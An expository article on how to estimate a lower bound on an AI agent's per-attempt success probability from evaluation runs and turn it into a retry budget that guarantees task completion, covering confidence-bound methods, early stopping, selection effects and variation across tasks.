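# Bounding an AI agent's per-attempt success probability to guarantee task completion

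## What a completion guarantee needs from evaluation data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. Agents fail often enough that the people who deploy them rarely rely on one attempt, meaning one complete try at the task that ends in success or failure. They usually run the agent in a retry loop, a program that calls it again after each failed attempt until a check passes or the attempts run out. The checker, which could be a test suite, a proof tool or a second model acting as judge, determines whether an attempt succeeded. The attempt budget, k, is the maximum number of attempts allowed on one task.

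If each attempt has a fair chance of success, enough attempts should make success nearly certain. A completion guarantee is a claim that the retry loop finishes the task with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. That probability depends on the per-attempt success probability, p, which is the chance that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. Evaluators can't determine p from the agent's source code, so they have to run the agent on test tasks and count successes.

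The loops are simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one in about a dozen lines of code. The program runs the tests and stops if they pass. Otherwise, it gives the model the error messages and a log of earlier failures, applies the model's fix, and repeats. A similar loop, which programmers call the "Ralph loop", gives an agent the same specification repeatedly until it succeeds. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026), which uses such a loop to build test programs for processor simulators, credits the idea to Geoffrey Huntley.

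### Safety, liveness and a model that may do anything

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens while a program runs, from liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety violation occurs at an identifiable point in the execution, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of execution, because the good thing could still happen. Termination is one of their standard examples of liveness. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The promise "this loop delivers correct work" therefore combines the safety property that the loop never delivers wrong work with the liveness property that it eventually delivers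 something.

An engineer can often prove the first part without knowing anything about the model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a loop around Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Only Coq's kernel determines whether a proof is correct, so no unverified proof can leave the system, however badly the model behaves. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) consider loops with a fixed budget and a checker the agent cannot write to. They prove that such a loop always stops within a number of attempts the operator can compute beforehand, and that it never reports a task as done without a verdict from the checker. Both results would hold even if the model produced random characters, so neither guarantees completion. A loop that uses up its budget and stops without finishing the task satisfies both.

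The second part, liveness, cannot be proved this way because it requires an assumption about the model. A proof that the loop eventually succeeds whatever the model does would have to cover a model that answers every request with an empty file, and that model never completes a task that an empty file does not solve.

Theorists of concurrent programs met the same difficulty decades ago. A scheduler that never runs some process can stop a correct program from finishing. In *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi proved termination only for fair executions, which excludes such schedulers by assumption. For a language model, the natural assumption is about probability.

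A completion guarantee needs a fairly strong assumption about the agent's chance of success on each attempt. Assuming only that a route to success exists is much too weak. *LoopSkill* (2026) found this with a protocol that required coding agents to pass a series of strict checks. The protocol's diagram contained a path to completion, but to follow it the model had to reproduce exact field names, pick the right identifier out of several and file its reports under the correct paths, among other things. The chance of meeting all these requirements was low, and no run completed the protocol.

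### From a success floor to an attempt budget

The guarantee depends on a success floor, a positive number that the probability of success never falls below on any attempt, whatever the task in scope and whatever happened in earlier attempts. The model may improve, get worse or repeat itself, as long as its chance of success on the next attempt is always at least this floor. In the formulas below, p is the floor.

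Take a loop that is about to make attempt t, after t−1 failures. Many different histories could have led to this point. In each of them the next attempt fails with probability at most 1−p, so the average over all of them is also at most 1−p. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is therefore at most 1−p times the chance that the first t−1 all failed. Start from the first attempt and apply this k times:

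P(no success in k attempts) ≤ (1−p)^k

None of this requires the attempts to be independent, which matters because the loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* feeds its failure log back to the model, making each attempt depend on the earlier ones.

The same inequality bounds the average number of attempts. Let T be the number of attempts up to the first success in a loop with no budget. The mean of T is the sum of P(T > k) over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Each term is at most (1−p)^k, and these bounds add up to 1/p, so the loop needs at most 1/p attempts on average.

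For a budget, choose the residual failure ε, the probability that the task is still not done after k attempts. The bound stays within ε when (1−p)^k ≤ ε. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1−p) is negative, so that dividing by it turns the inequality round, gives

k ≥ ln ε / ln(1−p)

With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is 6.908/0.357, or about 19.4, so the loop must allow up to 20 attempts. The chance of 20 failures in a row is then at most 0.7^20, about 0.0008. The loop takes at most 3.3 attempts on average, so most of the 20 are needed only in rare unlucky runs.

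| Success floor p | Mean attempts, at most | Budget k for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 688 |

Small details of the code can make the calculation wrong. The loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* runs the tests at the start of each round and asks for a fix at the end, so the fix from the last round goes untested. A limit of 20 rounds therefore allows only 19 tested fixes. At p = 0.3, the failure bound for 19 attempts is 0.0011, which narrowly misses the target.

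*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026), a paper about fair division, uses the same lemma for a randomised algorithm and states explicitly that the success probability must stay bounded below after every history. It also proves a version with a weaker condition, which is that before each attempt and after any history, the expected number of further attempts is at most H. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing more than 2H further attempts is then at most one half. The same bound applies after each block of 2H failures (rounded up to a whole number), so the probability of failure after r blocks is at most 2^−r. This version allows some attempts with no chance of success, provided better ones follow soon enough, but it requires a larger number of attempts. With H = 1/0.3, each block is 7 attempts long, and getting the failure probability below 0.001 takes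 ten blocks, or 70 attempts, compared with 20 under the floor.

### When every attempt has a chance and the loop still fails

It is tempting to think that any positive chance will do, since the loop can always try again. It will not, if the chance shrinks quickly enough. Let attempt t succeed with probability 1/(t+1)²: one in four at the first attempt, one in nine at the second, one in sixteen at the third. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is

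(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(k+1)²)

Each factor has the form (n−1)(n+1)/n², so most terms cancel between neighbouring factors, leaving (k+2)/(2(k+1)). The probability that every attempt has failed is therefore 75% after one attempt and 52% after twenty. It never drops below one half, so a loop with an unlimited budget would still have an even chance of running forever.

McIver and Morgan (2016), in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs*, compare this case with one where the chance of success shrinks more slowly, as 1/(t+1). There the probability of k straight failures is 1/(k+1), which goes to zero, so the loop finishes with probability one. The loop is still impractical, because reducing the probability of failure to ε = 0.001 takes 999 attempts and the expected number of attempts is infinite. An agent whose notes fill up with its own mistakes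 might plausibly follow either pattern, and the only way to find out which is to measure its success rate on later attempts.

The theory behind these examples goes back to *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983), which studies several processes that may make random choices while a fair but otherwise arbitrary scheduler decides which one runs next. For systems with finitely many states, the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for reaching a set of goal states with probability one. These conditions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Roughly, this is because a finite system has a smallest positive transition probability, which serves as a lower bound, while an infinite system may have no positive lower bound. McIver and Morgan rely on a more general "zero-one law", under which the chance of eventually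 reaching the goal is one if it is at least some fixed positive number from every state. The law still holds under what they call demonic choice, in which an adversary picks among the allowed probability distributions at every step. Someone who deploys a model and assumes nothing about it except the lower bound is in a similar position.

A language model reads a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent may be a finite system after all, in which case Hart and colleagues' result applies. But that result guarantees only that the loop eventually succeeds, which requires only p > 0. Setting a budget requires a numerical lower bound on p. If the smallest probability in the system were one in a billion, the budget for ε = 0.001 would be about 6.9 billion attempts.

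### The 4/δ theorem

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, December 2025) applies this reasoning directly to language models. Its LLM-Verifier Convergence Theorem concerns a model that writes software, working with a tool that tries to prove the software correct. The work passes through four stages. The model generates code, the code has to compile, the system finds loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, which the proof needs), and an automatic solver checks the logic. At each stage, the process moves on with probability δ and otherwise tries that stage again. This makes it a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one.

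The theorem states that for any δ above zero, the chain reaches the verified state with probability one, in 4/δ steps on average. This average is the sum of the four stages, each of which takes 1/δ steps on average by the earlier calculation. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves the general form, in which a job of n steps with a perfect verifier takes, on average, n divided by the per-step success probability. So δ is a success floor for one stage, and the theorem also assumes that it stays the same at all four stages and after any number of failures.

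Each step in this chain completes at most one stage, so an operator cannot use δ in the formula for k above. The job is unfinished after k steps exactly when fewer than four steps succeeded, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. At δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.001, the guarantee requires 39 steps, nearly twice the earlier 20.

Dantas and colleagues' shortcut for this calculation is wrong. They bound the chance of needing more than k steps by α(1−δ)^k, where α is a constant computed from the chain. At δ = 0.5 and k = 16, the bound is about 0.012% (with α = 8, the largest row sum of the matrix in their proof), but the exact chance is 1.06%, about 87 times higher. A larger constant would not fix the bound, because the chance of having exactly three successes after k steps includes an extra factor that grows with the cube of k. The paper's background section also gives the exact mean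 number of steps as 4/δ − 3, which would mean that a four-stage job takes only one step at δ = 1. This contradicts the theorem's mean of 4/δ, which is correct.

The abstract describes an "extensive empirical campaign" of over 90,000 trials in which every run reached verification. These trials are simulations of the chain, in which no language model wrote code and no verifier checked any. For each of nine preset values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, a short Python program ran 10,000 trials, each time drawing four random waiting times from the geometric distribution with that δ and adding them up. All 90,000 trials together took about a tenth of a second of processor time.

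The average step counts match the formula: 39.876 at δ = 0.1, where the theorem gives 40, and 8.012 at δ = 0.5, where it gives 8. This match was almost guaranteed, since the program draws from the distribution that the theorem assumes. The perfect success rate is also uninformative, because a trial counted as a success if it took at most 1,000 steps, and even at δ = 0.1 the chance of exceeding that is below 10^−40. The simulations do show that the shortcut is faulty. At δ = 0.5, their 99th percentile is 17 steps, as the binomial formula predicts, while the bound would have put it at 10 or fewer.

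None of this is evidence about the value of δ for a real model, or about whether δ stays constant between attempts. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work and note that δ may drift as a model's context fills up. They list values between 0.36 and 0.88 as typical, but these are success rates that other researchers measured. One of them, 0.479, is the share of theorems in a collection that Baldur, a system that writes whole proofs, proved on its first attempt. That figure would be the same whether Baldur had a 47.9% chance of proving each theorem or always proved 47.9% of them and never the rest. Retrying would work very well in the first case but would not help in the second.

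### What the evaluation has to supply

The guarantee is easy to calculate, but it depends on the value of p. Overestimating p is more serious than underestimating it, which only wastes some of the budget, because the error compounds over the attempts. Suppose an evaluation suggests p = 0.3 and the operator sets k = 20, expecting the loop to fail at most 0.08% of the time. If p is really 0.2, the loop can fail 1.2% of the time, and if p is 0.1, it can fail 12% of the time. The data therefore have to supply a lower bound on p, rather than a best guess, that allows for chance variation in a limited number of test runs.

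The bound must also specify which tasks it covers, because some tasks have p = 0 and no budget helps with those. *BenchmarkAnything* accepts only programs that its loop can build as a single self-contained file, and it sets aside the collected software that cannot take that form. A guarantee that included this software would be false for any k.

The history before each attempt matters just as much. An evaluation that starts every attempt from the same initial state measures p for a first attempt. It gives no direct evidence about the fifteenth attempt in a loop that includes a log of fourteen failures in the model's input, and the derivation requires the floor to hold there too. Either the test runs must include such histories, or the deployed loop must restore the initial state before each attempt, including any files that the last attempt changed.

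The last item is the agent's configuration: its model, instructions, tools, time limit, and stopping rules. Stopping rules are easy to overlook. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a loop for improving test coverage that ends on success, at a turn limit, or after two rounds without progress. If two failed attempts in a row count as two rounds without progress, the loop may stop after the second attempt, even if the turn limit allows more. The bound on failure at p = 0.3 is then 0.7², or 49%.

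## Bounding the success rate on a single task

The simplest case is one task that a fixed agent tries n times, always from the same fresh start, with x successes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the usual model for such data. The task has a fixed, unknown success probability p, and each attempt is an independent draw, like the toss of a biased coin. The number of successes X then follows the binomial distribution:

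P(X = x) = C(n, x) p^x (1−p)^(n−x)

where C(n, x) counts the ways to place x successes among n attempts.

The attempts must be independent in practice, as the statistical model assumes, but evaluation software can prevent this without the evaluator noticing. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool that saves money by storing model responses. It looks them up by prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum length, all of which stay the same when an evaluator repeats a task. With storage on, twenty attempts that send the same prompt would produce one response repeated twenty times. The tool has a setting that turns storage off, which an evaluator needs to use when estimating p.

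The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the first attempt, fix n, the confidence level 1−α, the residual failure ε and the formula for the bound.
2. Run all n attempts and count the successes.
3. Compute a lower bound L on p.
4. Set the attempt budget k to ln ε / ln(1−L), rounded up.

The example in this section is an agent that succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.001.

### Why the observed rate is not enough

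The simplest estimate of p, x/n, is above p roughly as often as below it, so an operator who uses it in (1−p)^k promises too much about half the time. Here x/n is 0.9, which puts the chance that three attempts all fail at 0.1³ = 0.001, exactly the target. But an agent with p = 0.8 also gets 18 or more successes in 20 attempts about 21% of the time, and its chance of failing all three attempts is 0.2³ = 0.008, eight times the target.

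A lower confidence bound is a rule for computing L from the data such that L ≤ p with probability at least 1−α, whatever p is. The probability refers to the evaluation: if many evaluators repeated it, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. It is safe to put L into the formula because (1−p)^k falls as p rises. Whenever L ≤ p, it follows that

(1−p)^k ≤ (1−L)^k

This holds for every k at once, so the operator can look at the data before choosing the budget without weakening the guarantee.

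The bound should be one-sided, because the guarantee can fail only if p is too low. Evaluators usually report two-sided intervals, which also account for p being higher than the data suggest. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its lower end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. With the exact method described below, using that instead of a one-sided 95% bound lowers L from 0.717 to 0.683 and raises the budget from 6 attempts to 7.

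### Six ways to compute a bound

**Wald.** The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. The Wald bound treats x/n as exactly normal and estimates its spread from the data:

L = x/n − z √( (x/n)(1 − x/n) / n )

For a one-sided 95% bound z is 1.645, and the example gives 0.9 − 1.645 × 0.0671 = 0.790.

The **Wilson** bound also uses the normal distribution, but computes the spread from the candidate value of p instead of x/n. L is the smaller solution of (x/n − p)² = z² p(1−p)/n. Here, L = 0.738.

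**Clopper–Pearson.** The exact method uses the binomial distribution directly. L is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one has probability α:

P(X ≥ x | p = L) = α

For 18 successes in 20 attempts, the equation is 190 L^18 (1−L)² + 20 L^19 (1−L) + L^20 = 0.05, which gives L = 0.717. The bound can exceed the true p only if x is so high that the probability of x or more successes is below α. All such results together have probability below α, so with α = 0.05 the bound is wrong less than 5% of the time. Software can compute L as the α-quantile of the Beta(x, n−x+1) distribution. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use the corresponding upper bound on a robot's probability of failure. They note that no method without added randomness can improve on it.

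**Hoeffding.** Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed rate can stray above p:

P(X/n − p ≥ h) ≤ exp(−2nh²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives L = x/n − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ), which is 0.9 − 0.274 = 0.626. The margin is the same at every observed rate, although results vary much less when p is near 0 or 1 than near one half.

**Chernoff.** The sharper form of the inequality takes this into account. It replaces 2h² with the relative entropy, a measure of how different two coins are:

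KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

For any q above p, the probability that X/n is at least q is at most exp(−n KL(q‖p)). Setting q = x/n and the bound equal to α gives L, the value of p below x/n at which KL(x/n‖p) = ln(1/α)/n. In the example, L is 0.667. Hoeffding's version follows because KL(q‖p) is at least 2(q−p)². Both inequalities also apply to partial scores between 0 and 1, for which the binomial formula is invalid.

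**Beta posterior.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for p and updates it with the data. If the prior is uniform on 0 to 1, the posterior after x successes in n attempts is Beta(x+1, n−x+1). *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to repeated attempts at each question in a benchmark. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, the posterior is Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 0.864 and a 5% quantile of 0.729. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the same quantile of Beta(18, 3), the posterior with one success removed.

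| Method | 95% lower bound, 18 of 20 | Attempts for ε = 0.001 | Confidence level holds for every p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate x/n | 0.900 (not a bound) | 3 | no |
| Wald | 0.790 | 5 | no |
| Wilson | 0.738 | 6 | no |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.729 | 6 | no |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.717 | 6 | yes |
| Chernoff | 0.667 | 7 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.626 | 8 | yes |

### How normal approximations fail on small evaluations

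The Wald formula is still common in evaluations of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 results) for each probability, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time.

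The shortfall is larger with 20 results. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that the nominal 95% Wald interval has an average coverage of 85.1% at that sample size, and coverage close to zero for the most extreme values of p. Bowyer and colleagues found that on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some intervals extended below 0% or above 100% and others had zero width.

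The zero-width intervals are the most dangerous for a completion guarantee. If all 20 attempts succeed, the estimated spread is zero and the Wald lower bound is 1, so a single attempt appears certain to succeed. An agent with p = 0.95 succeeds 20 times in a row 36% of the time, so its "95%" lower bound is false at least that often.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when successes and failures each number at least 5 or 10. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, concluded that such rules "cannot be trusted". *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) examined the errors on each side separately, as a lower bound requires, and found them controlled only with more than 40 successes and more than 40 failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need over 400 attempts to produce that many failures.

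### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Statisticians agree that the Wald interval should be replaced but disagree on the replacement. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend Clopper–Pearson and classify Wilson as unsound. Statistical model checking uses repeated simulation to estimate the probability that a system behaves correctly, which is close to the problem here.

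Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over values of p drawn from a uniform distribution, so low coverage at some values can be offset by high coverage at others, whereas Budde and colleagues require the stated coverage at every value. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, compared Clopper–Pearson with six other methods and found that only Clopper–Pearson strictly met the definition of a confidence interval. They also show that it is conservative; with 20 trials, its nominal 97.5% one-sided bounds commonly have coverage above 98.5%. They propose a compromise that requires the stated coverage only on average within each of many narrow ranges of p.

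A completion guarantee needs the stricter requirement, because the agent has one value of p on this task and the operator does not know whether coverage falls below 95% at that value. The values where it does include small ones, where the agent needs the most retries. Suppose that p = 0.01 and the evaluator makes 20 attempts. A single success is enough to push the 95% Wilson lower bound to 0.0112, above the true value. At least one success occurs 18% of the time, so the bound is false 18% of the time instead of 5%. From one success in 20, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of only 0.0026, which requires a budget of 2,694 attempts, compared with 612 under Wilson. The budget is so large because one success is very little evidence. In the 18-of-20 example, the extra caution does not increase the budget, since both methods give six attempts.

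Bowyer and colleagues' sample code uses the SciPy library to compute two-sided intervals, which can spoil the comparison. An evaluator can get a one-sided 95% bound from the same functions by requesting a 90% interval and using its lower end.

### When every attempt succeeds, or none does

If all n attempts succeed, the Clopper–Pearson equation becomes L^n = α, so

L = α^(1/n)

The Chernoff bound gives the same answer in this case, while Hoeffding's is much weaker (0.726 for 20 of 20, against 0.861). When n is large, α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so at 95% confidence the probability of failure is at most about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to work out how many test runs it takes to certify software. To show by sampling alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure.

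Retrying makes high reliability much cheaper to certify, provided that later attempts are as good as the first:

| Straight successes in the evaluation | 95% lower bound on p | Attempts for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 135 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 4 |
| 94 | 0.969 | 2 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 1 |

An evaluator who wants 99.9% reliability from a single attempt needs to see 2,995 successes in a row. Allowing one retry reduces that number to 94, and allowing 16 attempts in total reduces it to three.

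If no attempt succeeds, the lower bound on p is zero, and no budget gives a guarantee. After 20 failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139, so the task could be impossible or the agent could succeed 10% of the time. A uniform prior gives a positive lower bound even though the task may be impossible. The posterior after 20 failures is Beta(1, 21), whose 5% quantile is 0.0024, and putting that quantile into the formula gives a budget of 2,829 attempts. The positive bound comes entirely from the prior, which gives no weight to p being exactly zero.

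All-failure records are useful for showing that an agent will not finish a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies them for dangerous tasks made up of several milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, ten failures at each of four milestones can certify, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record covers only 10 attempts. Both results are upper limits on the chance of completion, but a completion guarantee needs a lower limit.

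### How many attempts the evaluation needs

Computer scientists call an estimate "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if it lies within a chosen margin h of the true value with at least a chosen probability. "Approximately" refers to the margin and "probably" to the confidence level 1−α. Hoeffding's inequality, applied on both sides, gives a sample size that works for any p:

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2h²)

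For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 attempts. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701 for the same precision, and fewer when p is close to 0 or 1. For a lower bound alone, ln(1/α) replaces ln(2/α), which reduces Hoeffding's requirement to 14,979.

When p is high, a retry loop rarely justifies such a narrow margin. With a margin of 0.05, the one-sided formula requires 600 attempts. If the agent succeeds in 90% of them, L is 0.85 and the budget is 4, compared with 6 from the evaluation of 20 attempts. The other 580 attempts therefore remove two retries that the loop would almost never use.

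When p is low, precision has to be measured by relative error rather than a fixed margin. The budget is then roughly ln(1/ε)/L, so halving the lower bound L doubles it, and subtracting a margin of 0.01 from a success rate of 0.01 gives a lower bound of zero. The relative error depends mostly on the number of successes, and if p = 0.01, the evaluator needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

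### Putting α and ε into one claim

The guarantee contains two probabilities. For 18 successes in 20, we can say with 95% confidence that a loop of up to six attempts leaves this task unfinished with probability at most 0.001. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs trained by trial and error, also separates the two. The confidence level describes uncertainty about the estimate, and the tolerated failure rate describes the risk the operator accepts in use. More evaluation data can reduce the uncertainty without changing the agent, while more retries can reduce the risk of failure but cannot correct a false bound.

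Sometimes an operator needs a single number. Consider the whole sequence of evaluating the agent, setting k and running the loop once. It can go wrong because the evaluation produced a false bound, which has probability at most α, or because the loop was unlucky despite a true bound, which has probability at most ε. The total is at most

α + ε

In the example this is 0.051, nearly all of it from α. This evidence does not support advertising the loop as 99.9% reliable overall. An operator who wants that figure can set both α and ε to 0.0005 before the evaluation. The Clopper–Pearson bound then falls to 0.529 and the budget rises to 11 attempts.

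A Bayesian calculation merges the two kinds of uncertainty by averaging (1−p)^k over the posterior. With the uniform prior, the probability that the next attempt fails is 3/22. A failure is itself evidence that p is lower, so the probability that the following attempt also fails is 4/23, and then 5/24. The product is

3/22 × 4/23 × 5/24 = 0.0049

The predicted failure rate for three attempts is therefore almost five times the 0.001 it seemed to be. Four attempts lower it to 0.0012, and five to 0.0003. These predictions are good for someone who accepts the prior, but they are averages over values of p and don't guarantee a failure rate for any particular value. The choice of prior can also greatly affect the result. Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older version of a model as prior data for a new one. This may speed up ranking models, but a guarantee based on it would depend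 on the assumption that the old version's successes are evidence about the new one.

### Stopping when the results look good

All the bounds so far assume that the evaluator fixed n in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and are tempted to stop after a good run.

Suppose an agent has p = 0.5, and the evaluator computes the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound after every attempt, stopping as soon as it exceeds 0.5. This can happen after only five attempts, since five straight successes have probability 1/32, which is below 5%. A single check after 20 attempts would give a false bound 2.1% of the time, but checking after each of the 20 attempts raises this to 9.9%. If the evaluation could continue forever, the probability of a false bound would approach one, because chance fluctuations would eventually push the bound above 0.5.

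*AV-AIVAT* (2026), on agents that play games, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) both warn about this. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is also a problem, because the interval's width and position depend on the same data. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten model-checking tools that choose the sample size from a target precision and found that only two used a sound method by default.

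The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all true at the same time with probability at least 1−α. The evaluator can then check after every attempt and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which divides the permitted error among the checks. The check after attempt n gets the share

α_n = 6α / (π²n²)

These shares add up to α over all n, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The evaluator puts each share into the two-sided Hoeffding bound:

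L_n = x/n − √( ln(2/α_n) / (2n) )

For 18 successes in 20 attempts, α_n is 0.000076 and L_n is 0.396. The attempt budget is 14, compared with 8 for the ordinary Hoeffding bound and 6 for Clopper–Pearson.

Much of that increase comes from allowing for unnecessary checks. An evaluator could instead plan four checks, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 attempts, and use a Clopper–Pearson bound with α = 0.0125 at each. The chance that any of the four bounds is false is at most 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05. If the evaluator stops at the second check with 18 successes, L is 0.651 and the budget is 7 attempts, one more than if the only planned check had been after 20 attempts.

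### Reporting the best of several agents

Selection creates the same problem even without early stopping. Vincent and colleagues illustrate it with 100 identical control programs. An engineer tests each program on fresh simulations, computes a bound for each, and picks the program with the best bound. Since the programs are identical, the chosen one did best only by luck, and its bound is likely to be too optimistic.

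The effect is already large with ten agents. If each has p = 0.7 and makes 20 attempts, a given agent has a 3.5% chance of at least 18 successes, but the best of the ten has a 30% chance. When that happens, the best agent's Clopper–Pearson lower bound is at least 0.717, which is above its true success rate.

The probability that at least one of m bounds is false is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities (the union bound). If the evaluator computes each bound with α/m instead of α, all m bounds, including the winning agent's, hold with probability at least 1−α. For ten agents, α/m is 0.005, and 18 successes in 20 give L = 0.613 and a budget of 8 attempts. If the agents' results are independent, the slightly larger value 1 − (1−α)^(1/m) can replace α/m. Vincent and colleagues tested this second correction on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning an egg, with 30 simulations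 per plan. They allowed a 20% error rate and repeated the selection 500 times. The corrected bounds for the winning plan met the intended confidence level, but the uncorrected bounds did not.

The evaluator can avoid the correction by using the first round only to choose an agent, then running the winner another 20 times and computing an ordinary 95% bound from the new attempts alone. This adds 20 attempts to the 200 already made, and the bound does not depend on how many agents were compared.

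That is an advantage because m is easy to undercount. If the developers chose the final version by its results, m has to include every prompt, model setting and tool configuration they tried on the task and abandoned. If the evaluator computed several of the bounds in the first table and reported the highest, m also has to include each method of calculation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set a similar condition for their certificates, requiring the combined procedure to have its own calibration if someone chooses the number of tests or the acceptance rule after seeing responses.

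## From one task to many: average success rates and pass@k

A bound for one task applies only to that task, but operators usually want to know how the agent will do on untested tasks. Benchmarks run an agent on many tasks and report one average success rate. Using that average as p in (1−p)^k almost always underestimates the probability that all k attempts at a task fail, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

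The success probability p varies between tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, shows three test problems that the model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving in one try. For ε = 0.001, these problems need budgets of 3, 38 and 1,379 attempts. A budget based on their average success probability, 0.36, would be 16 attempts, which would leave a 5% chance of failing the middle problem and a 92% chance of failing the hardest.

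The task mixture, F, is the distribution of p across a population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that it depends on the agent as well as the tasks, because how often each task comes up determines the weights and the agent's ability determines the values of p. Below, μ is the mean of p over the mixture, which a benchmark's average success rate estimates, and E[…] is an average over the mixture.

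### Why the average promises too much

Suppose an operator picks a task at random and allows k independent attempts. The probability that the task remains unfinished is E[(1−p)^k]. An operator who relies on the average computes (1−μ)^k instead. Jensen's inequality, which applies to any curve that bends upwards, shows that this is too low. The curve (1−p)^k lies on or above its tangent at μ:

(1−p)^k ≥ (1−μ)^k − k(1−μ)^(k−1) (p−μ)

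Now average both sides over the tasks. The last term disappears, because p−μ averages to zero, and this leaves

E[(1−p)^k] ≥ (1−μ)^k

When k is at least 2, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same p. With two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of p across tasks. As the number of attempts grows, the gap depends increasingly on the hardest tasks.

Suppose an agent has p = 0.95 on half its tasks and p = 0.05 on the other half. After ten attempts at each task, it has almost certainly finished the easy half, but it has failed every attempt on about 60% of the hard half, so about 30% of all tasks remain unfinished. Using the average p of 0.5 for every task would give an estimate of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Reducing the unfinished share to 0.1% takes 122 attempts per task.

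This agent's success rate falls with each attempt because the early attempts remove most of the easy tasks, while the agent itself stays the same. It succeeds on half the tasks at the first attempt. Hard tasks make up 95% of those that remain, so the second attempt succeeds only 9.5% of the time, and the third 5.2%. To someone who saw only these totals, the agent would seem to be getting worse.

### Predicted and observed success after several attempts

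*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares predictions based on average success rates with published results for two coding agents. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt, which predicts 86.7% within five attempts, but it solved 49.5%. OpenHands solved 26.8% in one attempt, which predicts 79.0% within five, but it solved 44.1%. Every attempt started afresh, so earlier failures could not have misled the agents. Yang attributes the gaps to correlated task difficulty, meaning that an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

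*Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025) reports the original experiment. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on 1,271 software tasks. The one-attempt rates cover all of them, while the five-attempt rates cover a random sample of 295. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 3 percentage points, so the change of sample cannot explain gaps of 37 and 35 points.

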